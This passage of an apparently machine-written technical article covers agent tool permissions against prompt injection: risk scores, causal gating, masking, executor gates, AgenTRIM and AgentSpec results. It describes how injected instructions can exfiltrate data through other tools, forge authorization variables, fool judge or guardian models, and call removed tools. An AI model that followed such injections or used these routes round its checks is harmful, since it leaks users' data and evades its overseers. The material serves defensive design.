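| 0.9 or above | Sending data outside and changing anything | `search_mail`, `read_mail`, `read_file` |

Reading a message from outside the company adds 0.3 to the score, reading a salary file adds 0.4, and all other actions add nothing. The employee asks for the usual reply to the supplier, but while looking for the project plan, the assistant first opens a budget sheet that lists the salaries of everyone on the project.

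| Step | Call | Risk added | Score | Tools lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_mail` for the supplier | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | `read_mail` on the supplier's message | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| 3 | `read_file` on the budget sheet | 0.4 | 0.7 | `send_email`, `share_file` |
| 4 | `read_file` on the project plan | 0 | 0.7 | No others |
| 5 | `create_draft` with the delivery date | 0 | 0.7 | No others |

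The assistant keeps `create_draft` because a draft stays in the employee's mailbox, so she gets a finished reply that she can check and send. If the assistant had opened the right file first, the score would have stayed at 0.3 and it would have sent the reply itself. This rule interrupts the supplier task less often than one that removes sending after any outside message and any internal file, because it treats the project plan as harmless. An injected instruction could still make the assistant send the plan to an outsider at a score of 0.3. If a developer gave the plan a weight of 0.3 to prevent this, the rule would again interrupt every supplier reply.

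In the third step of the rule, the software subtracts from the current set, A(t), so the set can only shrink during a session. If the software instead subtracted from the initial set, A(0), each time, `send_email` would return as soon as the score fell below 0.6. Refusing a call differs from both versions because it leaves the set unchanged.

The recorded reason for removing a tool helps a reviewer decide later whether to restore the assistant's access. An entry such as "opened a salary file after reading outside mail" is much more useful for this than a risk score of "0.7". Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends logging the agent's identity and role, the resource it used, the action, the time and the user it was acting for.

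### Removing a class of actions

Suppose the company also gives the assistant `open_page`, which loads a web page, and `run_command`, which runs commands on a computer. Removing only `send_email` would then do little to prevent a leak. The assistant could still upload the budget sheet with a command, or open a web address that contains the salaries, which would send them to whoever runs the site.

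Text can also leave by less obvious routes, such as an invitation to an outside guest or a comment in a document that the supplier can already open. If another program automatically sends everything in the drafts folder, `create_draft` is an outward tool too. Microsoft warns in its guidance that an agent connected to several systems, such as email and a code repository, can seem harmless to someone who checks one connection at a time, even though the connections together allow actions that nobody has approved.

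The usual solution is to label each tool with its effects and specify which effects are forbidden in each band. F(b) then contains every tool with at least one effect forbidden in band b.

| Tool | Effects |
|---|---|
| `search_mail`, `read_file` | Reads private data |
| `read_mail` | Reads private data, brings in outside text |
| `create_draft` | Changes the user's own data |
| `send_email` | Sends data outside |
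| `share_file` | Sends data outside, changes who has access |
| `open_page` | Brings in outside text, sends data outside |
| `run_command` | All of the above |

At a score of 0.7, the assistant now loses four tools. The list of forbidden effects hasn't changed, so the developer did not have to remember to add the new tools to it.

The software can also remove a class of read actions. After step 2, the assistant has read outside text but no salaries, so the software could block confidential files and leave `send_email` available. This is often the better choice for a task that has to end with a message. It doesn't help after step 3, because the salaries are already in the conversation.

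### When labels are wrong

Iyer and Babu found the tool `update_event` hard to label because it normally makes a small, reversible change to a calendar but could also move a legal deadline. They choose the higher label in such cases because a label that is too high only adds an authorization step, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool.

That argument works for their method, which makes a tool available once someone has confirmed the action. It is weaker when a tool stays removed for the whole session. If a cautious developer labelled `create_draft` as sending data outside, the assistant would lose its fallback along with the other removed tools. In the earlier example, a needless removal would then cause a loss of 2 instead of 0.2.

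A label that understates a tool's effects fails silently, because the log shows that the software removed every outward tool while one still works. It is sensible to treat an unlabeled tool as having every effect until somebody has examined it. Labels also shouldn't come from the tool's own description, because a malicious server could describe an upload tool as read-only. Microsoft notes in introducing its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source program that checks tool calls before they run, that anyone can host a tool server under the Model Context Protocol and that the server's descriptions go straight to the model.

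Removing a tool that has several effects can also block harmless work, even when the tool is labeled correctly. For example, removing `run_command` because it can upload files also stops the agent from sorting a spreadsheet. The developer can instead provide one version with network access and one without, so that the software removes only the first. Microsoft's guidance similarly recommends separate roles or separate tools for reading and writing, with limits on which resources, data and operations each can reach. The split works only if the second version cannot reach the network, which depends on where the software enforces the restriction.

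### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

The update rule starts with every tool available and removes some. Iyer and Babu's Risk-Aware Causal Gating instead starts with risky tools hidden and reveals each one only once a trusted step has authorized it and the task needs it. The method doesn't keep a running score.

The method keeps a state, s(t), which is the set of facts established so far. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its cost and its risk tier (low, medium or high). Medium- and high-risk tools also have authorization variables, which are facts that must be in the state before the agent may see the tool. For `send_email` the variable is `recipient_confirmed`, for `share_file` it is `share_scope_set`, and for a payment tool it is `payment_confirmed`. If R is the set of facts a tool requires and α is its set of authorization variables, the tool is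 admissible when

R ⊆ s(t) and α ⊆ s(t)

Every required fact and every authorization must already be in the state. Low-risk tools have no authorization variables, so they need only the required facts.

Before applying this test, the software plans a route to the user's goal. It gives each possible chain of tools a score and picks the lowest:

route score = number of steps + λ × total risk penalty

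A low-risk tool has a penalty of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The developer chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps the software will take to avoid risk. At the default λ of 2, using one high-risk tool counts as much as eight extra steps.

The software then shows the agent only the next tool or tools on that route, leaving out any not yet authorized. If none remain, it offers the lowest-risk trusted tool that can supply a missing authorization, such as one that asks the user to confirm the recipient. If no such tool exists, it withholds the risky action and asks the user for help.

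Iyer and Babu give the example of a request to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent searches, reads the email, writes a draft and sends it, and `send_email` appears only for the last step. If the user asks only for a summary of the same email, `send_email` never appears, because no route to a summary includes it.

All of this depends on who can set an authorization variable. Iyer and Babu allow only trusted sources to set one: a confirmation by the user, a verification tool or a system check. A tool that copies outside content into the state is not allowed to set one, so the sentence "the recipient has already been confirmed" in an email has no effect on `recipient_confirmed`.

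The benchmark puts this rule to a fairly hard test by counting `read_email` as a trusted source for `recipient_confirmed`, on the assumption that the tool takes the recipient from verified metadata and ignores the message body. But `read_email` also brings the attacker's text into the conversation, so in the Dana example, the step that authorizes sending also makes it more dangerous. The method also doesn't check the arguments of an authorized tool, so an injected instruction could still change the address or add confidential information to the reply.

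A running risk score would rise at the same step. The software can combine the two approaches by permitting `send_email` only when its authorization is in the state and the score is below the threshold.

### What RiskGate measured

Iyer and Babu tested the method on RiskGate, their own benchmark, which has 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. It contains 102 ordinary tasks and 80 that make a dangerous tool tempting when the agent has no authorization to use it. The scripted agent, which obeys every injection it can, produced these results:

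| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Every tool that could run now | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| The next tool on the route, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0% |

Showing the agent only the tools it needs next accounts for most of the reduction in visible risky tools, and it requires no risk labels. Risk labels and authorizations handle the remaining cases, where the shortest route goes through a dangerous tool.

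For the tests with real language models, Iyer and Babu wrote three versions of an attack on each of the 80 stress tasks, giving 240 attacked trials per method and model. For all seven models, the rate of high-risk calls was 25% under the filter that ignores risk and zero under Risk-Aware Causal Gating. All seven still completed every task that needed an authorized high-risk action. Average token use rose about 17%, from 2,101 to 2,456 per task, because the agent sometimes had to obtain an authorization first.

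The seven models all failed at the same rate, despite their very different sizes, because 20 of the 80 tasks contain a shortcut through a dangerous tool, and the filter that ignores risk exposes the tool in those 20. The 25% therefore reflects the tasks Iyer and Babu wrote. The test software also forced the models to select a tool wherever the service allowed it, so a model that saw only the dangerous tool may have had no real way to decline. And since the 25% comes from another filter, it does not show how much the method would improve on an agent with no filter.

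In another 240 trials, the injected text could write the authorization variable into the state. The success rate rose from zero back to 25%, the same as for the filter that ignores risk. A company that adopts the method should therefore put most of its effort into protecting authorization variables. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the tools and their outputs are simulated, and they say the most important gap is the lack of a test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

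With λ set to 0.5, attacks still never succeeded, but the agent completed only 89% of tasks and failed half of those that needed authorization. The penalty was too small to make the software choose the longer, authorized route, so it planned to use the dangerous shortcut, which the authorization check then blocked.

### Who may restore a tool

Risk-Aware Causal Gating makes a tool available as soon as the right fact arrives from a trusted source. The same requirement makes sense for restoring a tool that the software removed because of a risk score.

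The agent's own account should not be enough to restore a tool. The assistant might report that the supplier's message was genuine and that it needs `send_email` to finish. But it bases that report on a conversation that includes the supplier's message, so if the message contains an injection, the attacker may have shaped the report. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes Nadim Abdo, a vice president at Microsoft: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." The agent can still help by stating which message it wants to send and to whom, as long as someone else decides.

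For the supplier reply, that person is probably the employee. She can see the draft and the address and approve them with a button in the application, which text in an email cannot trigger. But she may not have the right to release her colleagues' salaries, so a message that contains them should go to whoever is responsible for that data for approval. Microsoft's guidance recommends giving every agent a named owner who is clearly responsible for approvals.

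Approving one message is much safer than restoring the tool. If the employee approves a fixed text to a fixed address, the executor can send it while `send_email` stays out of the permitted set. If she restores `send_email`, any injected instruction still in the conversation can cause the agent to call it at the next step.

If someone restores the whole tool only by adding `send_email` back to the list, the software will remove it again the next time it applies the update rule, because the score is still 0.7. The person restoring it also has to lower the score for a stated reason or create an exception to the rule, such as "may email this supplier until the task ends".

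### Flicker, expiry and resets

Some developers will want tools to return automatically when the risk has passed. This requires a score that can fall. Suppose the score keeps 80% of its value at each step before any new risk is added, and the software recalculates the permitted set from A(0) each time. With a single threshold at 0.6, `send_email` comes and goes:

| Step | What the assistant does | Score | One threshold at 0.6 | Removal at 0.6, return below 0.3 |
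|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads outside mail | 0.30 | Available | Available |
| 2 | Reads the salary file | 0.64 | Removed | Removed |
| 3 | Searches the mailbox | 0.51 | Available | Removed |
| 4 | Reads outside mail | 0.71 | Removed | Removed |
| 5 | Searches the mailbox | 0.57 | Available | Removed |

A thermostat avoids the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, which engineers call hysteresis. In the last column, the software removes the tool when the score reaches 0.6 and returns it only when the score drops below 0.3, so the tool isn't repeatedly removed and restored. With a single threshold, an attacker's instruction would only have to last until the next harmless step brought the tool back.

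Hysteresis doesn't make it safe to restore a tool, however. Three more searches would lower the score to 0.29 and restore `send_email`, even though the salaries and the outside messages are still in the conversation. Fading suits evidence that gets old, such as a burst of calls ten minutes ago, but not a record of what the agent has read, since the agent can use that information for as long as it stays in the conversation.

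Microsoft's guidance recommends keeping an agent's normal role small, granting extra privileges for one piece of work and withdrawing them automatically at the end. It warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. So if someone restores `send_email` for an hour, the software should remove it automatically when the hour ends. A removal should not expire in the same way, because the software would then return the tool to a session that may still be compromised.

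A score that only increases has the opposite problem. In the office example, two ordinary outside messages bring the score to 0.6, so an assistant that stays open all day would lose its outward tools before the second reply. The score needs an explicit reset, most naturally when the application discards the conversation and starts a new one. The application must also reset the permitted set, because under the update rule, returning the score to zero does not restore a removed tool.

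Resetting the score in the middle of a conversation would only hide the risk. Even a new conversation can inherit risk. If the assistant saved a draft containing an injected instruction, a later session could open the draft and mistake the instruction for the employee's own writing. To address this, the software can mark anything the assistant saves while its score is high and add the risk back to the score when a later session reads it.

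### Trust scores that recover with good behaviour

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000. The score falls when the agent violates a policy and can recover when the agent complies. The toolkit also has four levels of privilege, which Microsoft calls rings, and a kill switch that stops an agent immediately.

Recovery is useful for an agent that runs for months, because a single misconfigured task shouldn't restrict it permanently. A trust score lets the agent regain its privileges without anyone reviewing each case. A tool removed for the rest of a session can't be regained during that session, but the restriction ends when the session does.

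For prompt injection, though, good behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent will do next. The office assistant may have handled a thousand supplier messages correctly before it reads one with an injection. Good behaviour after a restriction is even less informative, because an agent without `send_email` cannot misuse it. If a violation deducted 100 points and each acceptable call added one, an agent could regain its privileges with 100 mailbox searches, perhaps within a few minutes. A developer could avoid this by counting only actions that resemble the violation, or by capping how much trust an agent can regain in a day.

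As of April 2026, Microsoft says that the toolkit judges each call separately and does not yet detect harmful sequences of individually allowed calls. In the office example, if policy permits both reading the salary file and sending email, doing one after the other would not lower the trust score.

The toolkit was in public preview at that point, and Microsoft's figures for it come from internal tests. On 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, an agent that relied only on safety instructions in its prompt had a policy violation rate of 26.67%, which is a reason to enforce rules in software. Checking a call against a typical set of rules took less than a millisecond, which suggests that enforcement adds little delay. Neither figure measures whether trust scores fall and recover at the right times.

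It would be reasonable to choose an agent's starting tools by its trust score, and to remove tools for the rest of the session in response to what it reads. A well-established agent could start with all six tools and a new one with four, and either would lose `send_email` and `share_file` if its risk score reached 0.6.

### Dynamic Permissions and Guardian Agents

Microsoft announced a similar commercial system on 19 October 2026. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) describes new features in Microsoft 365 E7, a package for businesses, and in Project Perception, a security system that itself uses AI agents. Project Perception had entered public preview on 3 August.

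Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* describes how Microsoft's controls work together. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent the authority an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it, and never more than the agent's user has. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* adds that the agent starts with no standing permissions. Dynamic Agent Risk updates a risk assessment as the agent works, using signals from its identity, data, network and actions. When the risk changes, Dynamic Conditional Access can block writing but still allow reading, narrow the data the agent can reach, shorten or revoke its access, or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, it can isolate or stop the agent.

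In Microsoft's example, which is close to the office assistant, an agent that processes expenses comes across suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its task. The system could take away its permission to approve expenses but let it keep reviewing them. Because the agent has its own identity, the employee's access is unaffected. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* reports this as one of the selling points.

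So far, these descriptions cover only what the system is meant to do. Help Net Security reports no attack success rate, rate of false blocks or comparison with fixed permissions. It quotes Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, as saying that the company already operates among "hundreds of thousands of agents" and has drawn on that experience. That number indicates scale, but it doesn't measure how often a restriction stopped an attack or interfered with legitimate work. The article also explains how permissions shrink and expire, but gives no rule for restoring one after the risk has fallen.

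Guardian Agents investigate why an agent's risk has changed, recommend or apply restrictions, and use what they learn to strengthen policies, while people keep control of consequential decisions. To investigate, a Guardian Agent presumably has to read some of the same material as the agent it supervises, including any injected text. AgentDojo avoids using a language model as judge because injected text could fool the judge too. A fooled Guardian Agent that can only remove tools causes a false block, but one that can also restore them may give the attacker `send_email` back. It would be safer to leave restoration to a person or a fixed rule.

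## Where the restriction is enforced

The permitted set that the update rule produces has no effect until software applies it. A developer can have it applied in five places: the prompt, the tool list, the model's output, the executor, and the accounts and networks that the tools rely on. Restrictions in the earlier places influence what the model proposes, while those in the later places determine what a proposal can do.

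The office assistant's score is 0.7 just after it opens the budget sheet, so the software has to remove `send_email` and `share_file`. In this example, the supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to email the sheet to an outside address.

### An instruction in the prompt

The simplest measure is to tell the model that it may no longer send or share anything. On recent Claude models, the application can do this partway through a conversation by adding a system message, which Anthropic says carries the same authority as the system prompt. The model still receives the definition of `send_email`, and the executor will still run the tool if the model calls it.

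An instruction is most useful against mistakes and overreach, because a model that generally follows instructions is likely to follow this one. The model also learns from the instruction that sending is restricted, so it can write a draft without first trying to send it. An instruction is much weaker against prompt injection, because the model then has two conflicting instructions and may follow the wrong one.

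Other defences that change only the text have similar limits. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on AgentDojo. Repeating the user's prompt lowered attack success from 24.3% to 11.9%, and putting markers around tool output lowered it to 15.4%. Neither defence forbids a particular tool, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well a direct prohibition would work.

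An instruction can also lapse too soon. Anthropic offers system messages that apply to a single turn, and a batch of tool results ends that turn. A prohibition sent this way would lapse after the assistant's next tool call, so a restriction meant to last the rest of the session needs an ordinary system message.

### Deleting the tool from the list

Deleting `send_email` from the tool list removes the description and schema the model would use to call it. The model is then much less likely to propose an email. The deletion also makes each request slightly cheaper, because OpenAI bills tool definitions as input tokens.

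The tool's name can still reach the model in other ways. If the assistant sent an email earlier in the session, the conversation contains a complete example of the call. An attacker who knows the name can also write it into the hidden instruction, along with the arguments. Ji's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) describes a related problem in Manus, a commercial agent. When earlier steps refer to tools missing from the current list, the model often makes malformed calls or invents actions, unless something constrains its output.

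A call to a removed tool can still run, because the executor looks up the function by name and doesn't check the tool list unless the developer adds that check. The error branch in OpenAI's sample executor catches calls to tools the model invented, but it would miss a call to a removed tool because the function still exists.

The remedy is to check every call against the current permitted set:

```
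def execute(call, permitted):
    if call.name not in permitted:
        return "Refused: this tool is not available."
    return FUNCTIONS[call.name](**call.arguments)
```

With this check, the hidden instruction fails even if the model obeys it.

### Masking the model's output

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software running the model picks the next token based on those scores. A mask sets the scores of forbidden tokens so low that the software cannot pick them. If the mask covers every way of writing the name `send_email` in a tool call, the model cannot produce a call to that tool, whatever the conversation contains.

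Manus uses masks of this kind. Software tracks the state of the task and limits which tools the model may name. Ji and his team gave related tools the same prefix, such as `browser_` for browser tools and `shell_` for command-line tools. The application can then write the start of the model's reply, up to the prefix, and leave the model to choose a tool from that group.

For the office assistant, a reply that starts with `read_` could only be a call to `read_mail` or `read_file`, so the assistant couldn't stop and report to the employee. Blocking only the two outward tools requires a mask on individual tokens.

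A developer who uses a model through a provider's service has less control over this. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, can reject a request in which the application has written the start of the reply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. OpenAI offers a ready-made alternative through `tool_choice`, the setting that controls whether and how the model calls tools. Setting it to `allowed_tools` restricts the model's calls to a subset of the tools on the list, and setting it to `none` has much the same effect as sending no tools.

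Strict mode makes a call's arguments fit the tool's schema, but it is not a substitute for a mask. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, the service builds the grammar for strict mode from the full list of tools, so the grammar still covers any tool that the developer has held back from the model for later.

A mask also doesn't stop actions that bypass it. The model could still use `run_command` to upload the salaries, and a second program that shares the executor could still call `send_email`. A `send_email` call that the model wrote just before the mask took effect could also still run.

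### What it costs to change the tool list

The main argument for masking a tool instead of deleting it is cost. A model's computation for each token depends only on the tokens up to that point. If two requests begin with the same text, the provider can therefore save the computation for that shared prefix and reuse it, which is called prompt caching. Caching matters a great deal for agents because they resend the whole conversation at every step. In Manus, a typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and the model reads about 100 tokens for each one it writes.

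Tool definitions usually sit near the front of the input. Deleting one changes the text there, so the provider has to reprocess everything that follows, including all the earlier calls and results. Masking a tool avoids this because it leaves the text unchanged. Ji therefore advises developers not to add or remove tools partway through a task unless they absolutely have to.

Anthropic's table of what invalidates its cache supports this. The cache covers the tools, then the system prompt, then the messages, and changing one part also invalidates those after it. Editing a tool definition invalidates all three. Turning web search on or off invalidates the system prompt and the messages, and changing `tool_choice` invalidates only the messages. In a long session the messages make up most of the input, so changing `tool_choice` invalidates nearly as much of the cache as editing the tool list.

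OpenAI gives caching as the reason to use `allowed_tools`, since a developer can vary which tools are available without modifying the list and so "maximize savings from prompt caching". But in *Problem with tool_choice causing caching issues*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that switching `tool_choice` from `required` to `none` for the final request appeared to lose the whole cached prefix. This single report doesn't cover `allowed_tools`, but `allowed_tools` is a value of the same setting, so a developer who plans to rely on it should first check how many tokens the service reads from the cache.

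To see how much money is involved, suppose the office assistant's conversation has reached 100,000 tokens, including 5,000 for the tools and the system prompt, and that ten more requests will finish the task. Since 7 October 2026, reading cached tokens on Claude Sonnet 5.5 has cost $0.10 per million, which Anthropic gives as 0.05 times the base input price. The base price is therefore $2.00 per million. Writing to the cache costs 25% more than the base price, according to Anthropic's *Manage tool context*, which makes it $2.50. Leaving aside the model's output and any new messages, the ten requests cost:

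| What the application changes | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the existing 100,000 tokens | 10 × $0.01 | $0.10 |
| `tool_choice`, once | $0.24 + 9 × $0.01 | $0.33 |
| The tool list, once | $0.25 + 9 × $0.01 | $0.34 |
| The tool list, before every request | 10 × $0.25 | $2.50 |

Removing a tool once, for the rest of the session, costs an extra 24 cents. In the cost formula, this is part of *c*, the loss that a removal causes whether or not the session was sound. If one unit of loss is a dollar and a needless removal would otherwise cause a loss of 2 units, the 24 cents raises the threshold only from 1% to about 1.1%. If the assistant can still write drafts and a needless removal would otherwise cause a loss of only 0.2 units, the threshold more than doubles, from about 0.1% to 0.22%.

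Changing the tool list before every request costs 25 times as much as leaving it unchanged. This is a drawback for methods such as Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which show the agent different tools at different steps. It is also another reason to avoid a score that repeatedly removes and restores tools.

The amounts are larger on more expensive models. On Claude Fable 5.1, where input costs $10 per million tokens and cached reads cost $0.25, one edit at 100,000 tokens costs $1.25 instead of 2.5 cents. Caching also saves proportionally more than it did in 2025, when Ji argued for masking. Cached input on Claude Sonnet then cost a tenth as much as uncached input, and on Sonnet 5.5 it costs a twentieth as much.

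### Removing a tool without losing the cache

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic announced that developers can add or remove tools between turns and keep the prompt cache, which avoids most of this cost. The feature is in beta and launched on Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

The application declares every tool at the start and never edits the list. To withdraw a tool, it adds a system message containing a `tool_removal` block. In Anthropic's example, the message withdraws `delete_branch` and includes a sentence explaining that deleting code branches is disabled for the rest of the session. A `tool_addition` block makes a tool available.

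AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* documents the same two blocks for Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. It also explains that the cache remains valid because the new message comes after the cached prefix and leaves it unchanged. Deleting that message later would invalidate the cache from that point on, so an application should restore a tool by adding another message and leaving the old one in place.

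On the newest models, editing the tool list can cause requests to fail as well as raise the bill. These models return blocks of reasoning, which the application sends back with its later requests. Anthropic checks that nothing before each block has changed, to stop anyone from reusing reasoning from one set of instructions under another. If the application has deleted a tool since the block was returned, the check fails. On Claude Fable 5.1, accounts created since 31 August 2026 then get an error by default. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, enforces the check for every account.

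Deleting `send_email` to limit the assistant to drafting could cause an error that accidentally stops it altogether. Sending the same request again doesn't help, but the developer can choose to have the service discard the affected reasoning. Changing `tool_choice` doesn't cause this error.

The removal block weakens the 2025 argument for masking on models that support the block. It leaves the tool's definition at the front of the conversation, so the cache survives and earlier calls never refer to an undefined tool. But the model can still read how to call `send_email`, so the executor's check is still as necessary as before.

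### Before the choice or after it

Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, helps compare these places. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) studies programs called shields, which keep an agent from taking unsafe actions. Each shield is built from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's environment. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent, check the chosen action, and substitute a safe one if necessary.

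Deletion and masking limit the model's choices before it picks a tool, so it can plan with the tools it has. The assistant can go straight to `create_draft` without first trying to send an email that the software will refuse. But deletion and masking apply to a whole tool. They can't distinguish a reply to the supplier from a message to a stranger, because neither message has been written yet.

A gate checks a tool call after the model has made it, so it can read an email's recipient and text. It works with any model, including one whose provider doesn't offer masking. A gate can also log attempts to call a removed tool, whereas a mask prevents those attempts. If the assistant tries to call `send_email` after losing access to it, it may be following an injection or only continuing an old plan. Either way, the attempt is worth recording and might justify a higher risk score.

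A shield substitutes a different action, which is harder to do in an office. Turning `send_email` into `create_draft` is sensible because the employee can read the text and decide whether to send it, but changing the recipient would be a guess. A shield's guarantee also holds only if its model of the environment is accurate, and nobody has a complete model of an office. A gate for an agent will therefore more often have to refuse the call or ask a person.

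### Rules at the executor: AgentSpec

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a call to a particular tool, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is a set of yes-or-no tests, called predicates, which must all be true for the rule to apply. The enforcement is what the software does when the rule applies.

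In one AgentSpec example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule's trigger is the transfer, its predicate checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and its enforcement is to require the user's confirmation. The payment to the son goes through immediately, but a payment to a colleague named Bob has to wait for confirmation. AgentSpec applies the rule after the model proposes the transfer and before any money moves, by intercepting the function that runs each step in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents.

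The language has four general enforcements: asking the user, asking the model to reconsider, running a predefined action, and stopping. Stopping ends the whole task, and so does a refusal by the user. No enforcement removes a tool while letting the agent continue, but a developer could get the same effect with a rule, because a predicate can examine everything the agent has done so far. For example, a rule for `send_email` could have a predicate that becomes true once the session has opened a salary file and stays true, and a predefined action that saves the message as a draft.

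Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The reported success rate of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the flaw the rules were written to detect. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

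The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third, a self-driving system, obeyed the law in all eight scenarios once AgentSpec enforced the relevant rules.

People wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the results are better evidence of whether the language can express a suitable rule than of whether the rules would catch an unfamiliar danger. Rules written by a language model did less well. OpenAI's o1, working from a tenth of the examples, wrote rules that caught 87.26% of the risky programs among the rest. For the household robot, 95.56% of the actions that o1's rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the unsafe actions. One rule banned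 all pouring, including watering a plant.

The gate itself is fast. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent and 1.11 for the robot. Runs averaged 25.4 seconds for the coding agent and 9.82 seconds for the robot. These figures exclude the time spent waiting for a user or a second model to respond.

A provider can also run the gate. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic added a setting called `auto` to Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. With this setting, Anthropic's server evaluates each tool call, then runs it, denies it or pauses for approval. Like most gates, this one decides on one call at a time.

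### Filtering and judging together: AgenTRIM

AgenTRIM, developed by Betser and colleagues at Fujitsu Research, combines a filter on tools with a gate on calls. Before deployment, it identifies which tools an agent actually has, because a gate can't restrict an unknown tool. It searches the agent's code for possible tools, runs the agent with a prompt designed to trigger each one, and keeps the tools that appear in the record of the run. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. But it depends heavily on the code. When Betser and colleagues hid five of an agent's 20 tools from the initial list, a further search recovered only about a fifth of the hidden tools.

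AgenTRIM then writes a new description of each tool based on what the tool did. By default, it labels tools that change something outside the agent as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk. Using observed behaviour makes it harder for a malicious server to disguise a tool. In one test, attackers hid instructions in tool descriptions to make the agent call a second tool, and the rewritten descriptions reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

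During a task, the agent proposes one or more calls at each step, and the filter applies three rules:

- If every proposed call is low-risk, the agent may use any low-risk tool.
- If every proposed call is high-risk, it may use only the tools it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, it may use only low-risk tools, and the other calls have to wait for a later step.

A language model then approves or rejects each remaining high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning. If it rejects a call, AgenTRIM blocks the call and records the rejection in the conversation, so that the agent is less likely to try again.

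The filter does less than its name suggests because it acts only on calls the agent has already proposed. A proposal to call only `send_email` always passes the filter, so only the judge can stop an injected email. A rejection blocks only that call, and the agent keeps the tool.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. Each cell gives the average percentage over five runs, first without any defence and then with AgenTRIM.

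| Environment | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 13.4 → 0.0 | 47.1 → 69.7 | 61.5 → 76.5 |
| Travel agency | 6.6 → 0.0 | 66.4 → 73.7 | 74.0 → 73.0 |
| Bank | 36.5 → 0.9 | 76.5 → 72.4 | 78.7 → 80.0 |
| Slack team | 56.4 → 12.7 | 60.9 → 58.9 | 80.8 → 80.0 |
| All | 24.3 → 2.3 | 60.4 → 69.2 | 71.1 → 77.1 |

AgenTRIM increased benign utility, which is unusual for a defence. The increase probably came from the part of AgenTRIM that summarises progress, rather than from the restriction itself. The undefended agent often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, and this part also tells the agent to avoid that. When Betser and colleagues removed it, utility fell significantly. In the same tests, AgentDojo's filter, which chooses the tools before the task starts, reduced attack success to 4.6% but also lowered benign utility from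 71.1% to 62.8%.

Most of the remaining attacks succeeded because of a single label. In the Slack environment, one injected instruction is simply to visit a website. AgenTRIM labels visiting a website as reading, so the judge never examines it, and this attack worked about half the time. The label for the office assistant's `open_page` includes sending data outside, so the judge would examine those calls, but this would also mean more checks during ordinary browsing.

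An attacker's text could also influence the judge, because the summary it reads draws on the outputs of earlier tools. Betser and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attacks, which were not designed to fool this judge. AgenTRIM also increased the average time per task from 4.92 to 8.84 seconds and roughly doubled the cost.

### Withdrawing the credential or the network route

A gate protects only against calls that go through it. Suppose the software has removed `send_email` from the office assistant but left `run_command`. The assistant could run a script that uses `send_email`'s credentials to connect to the mail server and send the salaries. The gate would receive only a request to run a script.

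Withdrawing the credential closes this route because the mail server enforces the restriction. If the assistant's access token allows reading and drafting but not sending, the server rejects the message no matter which program submits it. This requires the service to have separate permissions for reading and sending. The assistant also needs its own token, or the employee will lose the ability to send mail too. A token may stay valid for a while after it is withdrawn.

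Network limits restrict where the agent's software can connect. In Claude Managed Agents, a developer can list the permitted hosts for the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. Anthropic extended this list to the web search and web fetch tools on 7 October 2026. If the list is empty, neither tool returns anything. The drawback of using one list is that permitting a host for web fetch also lets commands in the sandbox send data there.

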